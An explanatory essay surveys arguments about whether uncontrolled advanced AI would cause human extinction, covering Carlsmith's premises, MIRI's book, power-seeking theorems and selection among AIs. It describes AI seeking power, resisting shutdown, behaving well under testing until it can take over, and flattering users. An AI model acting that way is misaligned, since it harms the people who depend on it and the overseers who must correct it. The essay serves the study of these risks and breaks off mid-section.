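# Would having no control over advanced AI lead to human extinction?

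## What it would mean to have no control over AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Some people have long argued that humanity would die out if nobody controlled such AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement in May 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The claim about uncontrolled AI is narrower because it is conditional. Someone can accept it and still expect people to keep control, or reject it and still think that losing control would be a disaster.

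The worry that people could lose control of machines is older than the electronic computer. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces it to fiction writers, including Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, thought that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that it is hard to make sure the purpose people put into a machine is the one they really want. In the mid-1960s I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, argued that a machine that could design better machines might quickly improve itself far beyond human ability. It would then be the last invention people needed to make, but only if it stayed "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

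### Control and alignment

People control an AI system if they can direct, correct, limit or stop it, whatever its own goals are. Alignment is the degree to which those goals match what people intend or value. An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers, or people in general, want. A system can be controlled without being aligned, like a chained dog that wants to bite, or aligned without being controlled, like a friendly dog off the lead.

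Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that strong enough safety measures might control a misaligned system, though they add that researchers dispute whether any measures would be strong enough for a highly capable one. They also say that an AI that perfectly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable. That seems right only if the developers intend, among other things, to stay in charge. An AI could be aligned in the looser sense of caring a great deal about human welfare and still decline to return control because it judged that people would use it badly.

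Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, describes four levels of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it has some common sense and pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it believes a workout would do them good.

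With each level, the car becomes less likely to do something stupid on command, and the passenger has less say. Literal obedience is dangerous, and in some cases impossible (no machine can fully obey the order "Disobey me"). Full delegation may be pleasant, but it puts the AI in charge. Uuk and colleagues say control is lost when the two middle levels fail and developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but he concedes that losing control need not mean an existential risk, just as the car that favors the gym takes over without harming its passenger.

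*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even people who write at length about losing control seldom establish what control is. It proposes a broader definition, the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people ultimately care about things like the food supply or their friendships, and control over machines is at best a means to them, which may not be enough on its own. Control also comes in degrees, depends on who is supposed to have it, and can be lost through disruption without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues accept that, by this definition, losses of control have been possible for a long time. The definition is a good reminder of why control matters, but it is too broad for testing the claim about extinction, which concerns the extreme case where nobody tries, or nobody is able, to direct, correct,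 limit or stop advanced AI.

### How people could end up without control

People could choose not to control AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the deliberate release of AI systems that pursue goals on their own as one route to loss of control. It points to two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as early signs, and says some agents already earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. It adds that scientists now have credible fears of AI systems becoming something like an invasive species in cyberspace.

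People could also try to control AI and fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this would require AI systems to have the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Regaining control would then be impossible or extremely difficult. Or people could hand over power bit by bit. Competition and growing trust could lead organisations to delegate decisions to AI until those decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee in practice. Researchers call the broad version of this gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any seizure of power.

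These routes differ in what the AI must be able to do. Both the Singapore document and the International AI Safety Report judged in 2026 that AI systems lacked the capabilities to bring about a loss of control. That judgment applies mainly to AIs defeating people who are trying to stop them. People could decide to stop trying to control AI whatever its capabilities, although the resulting harm would still depend on what the AI can do. In the gradual case, each system might do more or less what its owner asked, so there would be no rebellion to put down.

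### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people often confuse. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous, healthy and even rich, but they have lost for good any real influence over where civilisation goes.

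Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment would each require different things to fail. Showing that humans would go extinct requires explaining how every population would die, even though populations are scattered and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. Showing that a collapse would be irreversible requires explaining why the survivors would never rebuild, not just why recovery would take a long time. Showing that disempowerment would be permanent requires explaining why people would have no realistic way to regain control. Evidence that AI could wreck the world's financial system, or that people already defer to it too much, leaves most of this unexplained.

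A little arithmetic makes the point. Call it an AI takeover when AIs gain effectively all power against the will of people. The risk of extinction by that route is

P(extinction by takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover).

Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover has a 40% chance of happening, and that it would have a 25% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of permanently ending human influence. The risk of extinction from a takeover is then 10%, and the risk of permanently losing influence is 36%. New evidence that doubled the chance of a takeover would double both risks, but it would not show whether the 25% figure was right. Most research on loss of control concerns the chance of a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating the three outcomes as independent and multiplying the chances of avoiding each, since one event can cause several of them.

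Writers on AI risk do not always keep to these distinctions. Amadori and colleagues use the name "extinction doctrine" for a school of thought that also predicts futures in which people survive under permanent subjugation. They chose the name because extinction is the school's most common prediction and the other outcomes are about as bad and as final. That may be good enough for deciding whether to build such AI, but it doesn't help answer whether everyone would die. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates cases by severity more carefully. It sorts them into deviations, which people can contain fairly easily; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe. Extinction belongs only in the last category. But the study leaves out disempowerment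 as too uncertain, so its scale has no clear place for a world in which people live on comfortably but decide nothing.

Slow routes raise the same difficulty. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open takeover with an accumulation of smaller harms that weaken society until some trigger causes irreversible collapse. Even if that account is right, it would take a separate argument to show that collapse would lead to extinction. Loss of control and extinction could also be years apart. Amadori and colleagues quote the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty.

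### The argument in five steps

The case that uncontrolled AI would lead to extinction can be laid out as follows.

1. People build very capable AIs, and in the end superintelligence: AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. The goals of these AIs give human survival little or no weight.
3. The AIs can prevail over people.
4. What the AIs then do is incompatible with human life.
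5. Nothing leads them to spare us.

Published versions of the argument are usually shorter. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, sets out the argument in two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise covers steps 2 to 5, where most of the disagreement lies.

Other versions of the argument stop short of extinction and could be sound even if billions of people were still alive. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an argument that people will build AIs that pursue goals autonomously, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and select the AIs for competence until the AIs gain power. Its conclusion is that AIs will direct the future in ways at odds with human welfare. Uuk and colleagues summarise a four-premise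 argument, published by Dung in 2025, that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

Steps 4 and 5 have to close that gap. A common reason for believing step 4 is that people need very particular conditions to survive and a powerful AI would have no reason to maintain them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls this the Human Fragility Argument. Because "most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable to humanity", the argument goes, releasing an AI too powerful to stop, with no effort to make it safe, would probably bring about one of those states. Amadori and colleagues give the example of an AI that might cover the planet's surface with data centres and energy infrastructure to get computing power. Step 5 is separate because an AI able to do this might still leave people some room, out of slight regard for them or because they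 were useful.

Having no control over AI would make step 3 easier, since an AI would not have to outwit people who were not trying to stop it. It would also remove the chance to correct a mistake made at step 2. But it would not establish all five steps, because it leaves open what the AI's goals are. Developers could in principle align an AI well and then give up control of it. The need for all five steps to hold also lowers the overall probability. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all five at about 33%, which is far from certain but still a very high probability of everyone dying.

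### Reasons for doing nothing

Some people have seriously defended not trying to control AI, or at least held views that would lead to that. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys these views. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains.

Many of these people thought AGI was too distant to worry about. Gordon Moore, Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker called it remote. Bringsjord held that believing in AGI this century was a matter of faith. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought ethical concern was too scarce to devote to such unlikely futures. Others expected some form of AGI but saw little danger in it. Bryson thought its dangers were no worse than those of other technologies. Whitby observed that, historically, the most intelligent people have not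 usually gained the most authority. Deutsch argued that superintelligence could not exist, because human minds can already reason about anything and computers could at best speed up the experimental work. A few writers held that it would not matter if machines destroyed us.

Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that ignoring the risk completely requires a confident belief in at least one of four propositions: AGI is very remote, it poses no major risk, very little effective work is possible yet, or our destruction would not matter. They found none of the four convincing. Experts disagreed too widely about when AGI would arrive for anyone to be confident it was far off. They compared the risk with that of asteroids, which people think worth studying even though a high estimate, one civilisation-threatening impact every hundred thousand years, gives a chance below 0.1% per century. They also argued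 that an AI could be dangerous without being much cleverer than us, because it could copy itself, coordinate with its copies, or just think twice as fast. They did not think it was too early to start work, because it is better to learn that a type of design is unsafe before anyone has invested heavily in it.

By late 2026, remoteness is by far the weakest of the four. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes leading models as increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and as better than PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols. In 2025, Amadori and colleagues could still cite Andrew Ng for the view that AGI was many decades away, and Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and François Chollet for the view that current methods would not produce it. The doubt about current methods can remain reasonable despite a good deal of progress,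 but it is a reason to question step 1 and hardly a reason to ignore AI.

The belief that AI poses no major risk of this kind still has the most defenders. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents, including LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to take over much human work while economies, states and the human species carry on. The *International AI Safety Report* found that experts differ greatly on how likely a loss of control is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formally reconstructs a more modest argument that the risk needs no special effort. On this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only where there is human frailty, and we have good reasons to reduce that frailty anyway, so there is little need to devote significant resources to superintelligence or takeover. Even if the premises are true, the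 conclusion follows only if ordinary efforts to reduce frailty would be enough and would come in time.

The idea that no useful work is possible yet has become hard to defend, now that researchers test AI systems for the relevant capabilities and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires assessments of loss of control. The remaining version is the stronger claim that control will never be possible. Some people still believe that our destruction would not matter, and some of them would welcome AI as humanity's successor.

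Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey lists what it would take to ignore the risk, which leaves out two positions held by people who have considered the risk and would accept it. A person can believe that advanced AI is near, that it might kill everyone, that safety work is possible and that human survival matters, and still oppose attempts at control, either because they expect the attempts to do more harm than the AI would or because they think the benefits of going ahead are worth the gamble.

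## Theory: what an uncontrolled AI would be expected to pursue

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument are that advanced AIs would have goals that give human survival little or no weight, and that they could achieve those goals even if people opposed them. Philosophers and computer scientists began arguing for both steps before there were very capable AIs to study, so they reasoned mostly from what having a goal implies.

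### How a harmless goal could become dangerous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, illustrates it with a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing and doesn't lead it to try to win. The thesis is only about what is possible, and Carlsmith points out that intelligence and particular goals could still tend to go together in practice.

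Orthogonality alone would give people no way to predict what an AI would do. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, makes some prediction possible. Both Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it. Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

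An AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have a reason to resist being switched off or given a different goal, because either would leave it calculating fewer digits. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and pi has infinitely many, so it would also have a reason to keep acquiring computers and the metal, land and electricity they require. People need land and electricity too, and they might switch the AI off. Bostrom concluded that such an AI would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats, which could include humans.

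An AI could try to avoid being shut down without malice or a survival instinct, because being shut down would stop it from completing its task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that fetches drinks: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

Giving up control would weaken two of the AI's reasons for conflict with people: that they might switch it off and that they might change its goal. Neither reason would disappear, because people could change their minds or build a rival AI. The AI's need for resources would stay the same.

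### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make the starkest version of the case in a book published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same argument more briefly. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

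The argument is that an AI useful for long tasks has to notice unexpected obstacles, find ways around them and keep going. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which will abandon any plan but never stops trying to win. MIRI means only this kind of persistence when it says an AI has a goal, so the AI doesn't need feelings or desires like ours. Even without them, an AI that is good at long tasks will tend to treat anything in its way as an obstacle, including people who want to stop it.

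Developers would then have to give the AI the right goal, and MIRI thinks they don't know how. Engineers set up a learning process that adjusts a modern AI until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it directly. They don't fully understand the result, which is why MIRI describes such AIs as grown and not designed. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with human evolution, which selected only for passing on genes but left people wanting sweet and fatty food. Those tastes were a decent guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Likewise, an AI that learned to please people in training might be pursuing something else that pleasing them happened to bring about, and it might dispense with people once it had better ways of getting it.

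Testing wouldn't necessarily reveal that an AI wanted power, because such an AI would have every reason to behave well until it could take it. MIRI compares testing a powerless AI to giving someone power in a board game, while they know they are being watched, to find out whether they would abuse high office. The first real test would come when the AI was able to take over, which would be too late to learn from a failure.

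MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects it to win a conflict with humanity for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the 11th century.

Hardly any of this depends on whether people try to control the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect attempts at control to fail, so they think a superintelligence would lead to the same outcome whether or not people tried to control it. Anyone less pessimistic has to ask how much of the danger would come from giving up control.

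### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and revised in 2022, is more cautious and makes it much easier for readers to identify exactly where they disagree. He breaks the argument into six premises about what will be true by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would involve: 65%.
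2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
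6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures: 95%.

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith didn't put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Multiplying many probabilities can also make the estimate too low, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain and because a catastrophe could happen without all six being true. He reworked the argument with only three premises and still got about 5%, though he doubted that this removed much of the bias.

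The argument's conclusion is also about people losing power (premise 5) and how bad that would be (premise 6), not about extinction specifically. Carlsmith lists extinction as one way an AI might disempower people, along with several that leave them alive.

He differs from MIRI most over premises 3 and 5. He thought removing an AI's tendency to seek power might not be very hard, particularly if developers selected strongly against it in training. He also thought people would often contain the damage and learn from it. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, would be terrible but far short of ending human influence.

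Carlsmith's estimates are for a world in which people try to keep control of AI, so they need adjusting before they apply to a world in which nobody does. If the systems exist and there are strong incentives to build them, premises 1 and 2 are true, and the probabilities of the other four multiply to about 10%. If, in addition, nobody tries to limit or correct the systems, the extreme case is to set premises 4 and 5 to 100%, which raises the product to 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%.

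That is nearly four times as high, and almost all the remaining doubt is about premise 3. Even 38% may be too low on Carlsmith's own view, because his 40% for premise 3 assumes that developers keep realistic control over what a system can do and where it operates. But the calculation shows why someone could think that giving up control would be reckless and still not expect catastrophe, since the AIs might never seek power over people.

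### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves around a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. A reward that comes one step later counts for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A state gives the agent power if the agent could do well from there under a wide range of possible rewards. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their definition as

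Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, after discounting. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

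The main idea is based on counting. Suppose a very patient agent can end up permanently switched off or permanently in one of nine spots in a room. If ten different rewards are assigned to these ten outcomes at random, the highest reward is equally likely to land on each of them, so being switched off is the agent's best option only one time in ten.

In a more general result, Turner and colleagues compare two states, one of which offers all the options of the other once the labels are changed to match. They prove that, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards make the state with more options more powerful as make the other state more powerful. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be the best choice. Being switched off leaves an AI with no further options, so it is usually not the best choice.

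The proofs assume that the agent always chooses perfectly, although Turner later extended the results to many less perfect agents. They also treat every rearrangement of the rewards alike, whether or not training could produce it. The proofs are about keeping options open, and their models include no people for the agent to harm. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

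The philosopher David Thorstad had already criticised the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In the 2026 paper he argues that they are about the wrong kind of power. Being better able to achieve one's goals is useful even to an agent that wants to help humanity or save the whales, so AIs seeking it would be little evidence about whether they would disempower anyone. An agent also won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

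He also objects to the counting of states. He imagines replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can do nothing but count sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. If they did, there would be an easy way to make AIs harmless. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them accordingly. In that case, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do, and the fact that "off" is only one state is little evidence about whether an AI would resist it.

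I find no answer to this objection in the theorems. It doesn't affect the informal argument about pi, though, because that argument depends on what computers can do for the AI, not on the number of states.

Gallow concedes more to Bostrom's side but still finds little support for it. He supposes that a superintelligence, whom he calls Sia, has desires picked at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. For any two options, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. They tend to favour certain kinds of choice only when she has more than two options or when one choice leads to another. She is then somewhat more likely to pick acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires and to make choices that allow more choices later. For example, if she can take a prize today or wait and choose among many others, she will probably wait, because the best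 of the later prizes is likely to be better than today's.

None of this is a bias towards survival or resources. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia is more likely to play Russian roulette than to take a safe option that ends the game, since surviving a round brings further choices. He also stresses that an act can become more likely and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will almost certainly say some other number.

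Gallow's result depends on picking desires at random. A random desire assigns values to possible worlds with no pattern, whereas the desire to compute as many digits of pi as possible is open-ended, and more computers nearly always help satisfy it. Instrumental convergence looks much stronger for open-ended goals like this. The practical question is whether developers will build AIs with open-ended, long-term goals. They have commercial reasons to build at least some.

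Other philosophers dispute particular links. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is a convergent goal but finds that this often doesn't help predict behaviour, because many options don't differ clearly in how much power they bring. It finds that convergence is more predictive when an agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence that nobody was trying to control might well have that chance.

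### Goals that come from training

The theoretical case for extinction is weakest in its assumptions about an AI's goals. Developers train AIs to be useful and to behave well, so those goals won't be random. If the training works, an AI might do people no harm even without human control.

Thorstad agrees that training will probably miss its target by some amount. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but a catastrophe requires an AI that cares so much about its goals, or so little about people, that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve them. Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, and it refused, replying that its aim would be to save lives and reduce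 suffering.

In response to this sort of evidence, MIRI argues that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. That seems right, though GPT-4o's reply does show that it understood what was wrong with the plan, which makes the old picture of AI as a genie that misreads its orders less plausible. But the reply doesn't show what a much more capable system would do with a real opportunity.

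Some reviewers of the book question an earlier step in the argument, that a capable AI must come to want things at all. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish this, although the reviewer later added that a recent Anthropic experiment suggests it might be starting to happen. Gallow raises a similar doubt, noting that plenty of technology does jobs for us without wanting anything. MIRI would reply that its argument needs only persistent behaviour like Stockfish's, and that nobody can do long and difficult projects without it. This is a good reason to expect AIs to pursue the tasks they are given, but a weaker reason to expect them to have aims of their own that outlast those tasks. The difference matters because an AI that stops when its task is done has much less use for the planet's resources.

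The comparison with evolution has drawn the most criticism. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that natural selection couldn't have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. AIs learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, from an enormous amount of human writing, so training can make use of them. As Carlsmith says, knowing what honesty is doesn't guarantee caring about it, but it makes training more likely to produce something close. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes the simpler point that people still want to have children, even though some use birth control, which looks like a failure of what evolution "trained" them for.

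In *More Was Possible*, Collier thinks that training AIs on human text may count against MIRI's conclusion. When chatbots have acted against people's interests, their motives haven't been especially alien. Flattery, for instance, keeps users coming back. She also notes that Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed engineers would design AIs by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would shift drastically as it rapidly improved itself. If that is the real reason, how people first made the AI hardly matters, and the discussion of modern training in MIRI's book adds little to its argument.

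Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the history and say that both arguments lead to the same conclusion. But the two arguments need different evidence. Good behaviour in today's models is some reason to doubt that training produces alien goals, but very little reason to doubt that values would change during rapid self-improvement.

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AIs built with current methods will have strange motives, and he accepts that extreme pursuit of even slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world with almost nothing that people value. He mainly disagrees about what safety requires. In his view, developers can aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, rather than one they would trust to run the universe. The AI could refuse much as a decent person refuses to steal, without needing to work out the long-term consequences first. It could still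 be quite odd in other ways, just as image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, yet people find them reliable enough to use.

This is a strong reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, but part of it no longer applies if people give up control. The safety of an AI that reliably follows instructions depends on people paying attention and correcting it, which nobody does in a world without control. A firm aversion to harming people or taking power could still protect us, because it doesn't rely on anyone watching. But developers would have to instill it correctly beforehand, and it would have to hold up as the AI grew more capable and found ways to get what it wanted without technically violating it. Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien AIs smarter than us to turn down chances at power.

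### Whether the AIs would prevail

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier argues that this makes sense only if AI leaps suddenly from below human ability to far above it, so that researchers learn little about aligning a superintelligence from work on earlier systems. By her count, their book mentions that leap in two sentences of the introduction and never defends it. Many researchers expect several competing AIs to become more capable over years, which would give people plenty of chances to catch them misbehaving. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a sudden leap, but Collier was not persuaded.

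He has a point about the last step. However slowly AI improves, there must be a first occasion on which an AI could take over if it tried, and no earlier test is quite the same. But if AI improved gradually, people would know much more about what to expect on that occasion, and it would be harder to justify near-certainty that everything they had learned along the way would fail.

The philosopher Will MacAskill holds roughly this view. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high". He gives a range of 1% to 40%, and his own estimates have been towards the lower end. He favours pursuing many partial safeguards at once, including ways to slow things down. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, it will produce three to five years' progress in one year, which is very fast but not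 a jump to godlike ability. He gives a much larger acceleration a 10% to 20% chance.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that critics misstate the book's position. Yudkowsky and Soares think that present safety work is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill answered that this leaves open how anyone can be so sure it will be insufficient, even with extra time and help from AIs. Another participant asked why anyone should be confident that it will be enough. Neither side can settle the matter by assigning the burden of proof to the other. Being unsure that safety work will be enough is a reason to think the risk is serious, but a chance of extinction above 90% needs much stronger support.

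MacAskill's range is also a forecast for a world that is trying to prevent a takeover. Most of the reasons to doubt step 3 likewise assume some control, because they rely on people noticing warning signs, containing the first failures and using other AIs to help. If nobody did any of this, a superintelligence that sought power would face little opposition except from other AIs. It might not need a war either, since Carlsmith observes that an AI could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want. So the theory supports step 3 fairly well for an uncontrolled superintelligence, even if nobody knows how quickly AI will reach that level.

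Step 2 has weaker support. Orthogonality makes indifferent AIs possible, and instrumental convergence explains why an AI with open-ended goals and little regard for people would compete with them for resources. Neither establishes how likely training is to produce such an AI, nor do the theorems, which leave training out. Even if training did produce one, whether people would survive after AIs had won is a separate question. Gallow concludes that philosophers can't work out future AIs' desires from the armchair, and that finding out will take careful empirical work.

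## Evolution, economics and history: displacement without hostility

Another argument depends less on what goals training gives AIs. Suppose developers give most AIs decent goals, but the AIs still vary, and companies and armies keep whichever ones work best. The AIs that end up running the world may then be those that devote the fewest resources to human welfare. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI aiming to kill people.

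### Natural selection among AIs

The evolutionary version of the argument comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

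AIs seem to meet all three conditions. Hospitals and armies want different AIs, developers reuse the designs and data behind old models to build new ones, and people copy what works. So few people dispute that some selection will happen, but they disagree about which traits will spread.

Hendrycks expects some of these traits to be good, such as being useful. But AIs that only appear useful, are hard to switch off or are good at acquiring resources could spread too. He imagines a company that tells its AI "don't break the law" and a less responsible one that tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law". The second AI can do everything the first can, plus a few more profitable things, so it will tend to do better and other companies will imitate it. Hendrycks calls such an AI selfish, meaning only that its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense. Male lions, for example, often kill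 cubs that other males fathered, which accounts for about a quarter of cub deaths. They do this because lions that kill cubs leave more offspring, not because they are wicked.

Competition also tends to remove the people who might notice the AI's mistakes. At first, a company's staff check the AI's work carefully. After a year without corrections, the checking looks like a waste of money, so the company drops it, gives the AI vaguer instructions and lets it control a bank account. Companies that keep checking are slower and pay more. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts the same for armed forces, whose leaders will see that machines are faster than human operators and potentially cheaper. Hendrycks thinks AI developers have already given up some oversight for better performance. Engineers could read the rules that IBM's chess computer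 Deep Blue followed in 1997, but they gave up that transparency for systems that learn for themselves and perform much better.

Small advantages compound quickly. Suppose one AI in a thousand is unscrupulous, and in each round of copying people make 10% more copies of each unscrupulous AI than of each of the others. After 100 rounds, about 93% of all AIs are unscrupulous. But if inspectors find and delete 15% of the unscrupulous AIs in each round, they die out, because 1.10 × 0.85 is less than 1. Inspection, regulation and lawsuits are selection pressures too. Giving up control of AI would remove these pressures and leave the ones that come from competition.

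Customers would still exert some pressure on how AIs behave. People bred wolves into dogs, and an AI that cheats its users should sell badly if they find out. This is a good reason to doubt that selfish AIs would spread as long as people choose which AIs to copy and can tell good ones from bad. The reason weakens as the AIs' work becomes too complicated for people to judge, and it no longer applies once AIs do most of the choosing.

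Animals often evolve to cooperate, but Hendrycks thinks the usual causes of cooperation mostly wouldn't lead AIs to cooperate with people. Animals return favours, but people may have little to offer a far more capable AI, just as ravens have little to offer people. Animals help their relatives when the benefit, multiplied by how closely they are related, exceeds the loss to the helper, but AIs are related to each other and not to us. Cooperative groups beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AIs might do better without slow human members. AIs might also reason their way to morality, but that would protect us only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for people, and the AIs act on them.

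Hendrycks says that unprecedented coordination could prevent this competition, and he proposes ways to design AIs and institutions to counteract it. People usually survive losing a job to a fitter competitor, so his argument explains why AIs would replace people in positions of influence much better than it explains why they would kill everyone.

### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if AIs aren't selfish. In its account, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions can't function without people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Cafés sell coffee because people have money to spend,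 and people have money mainly because somebody needs their work.

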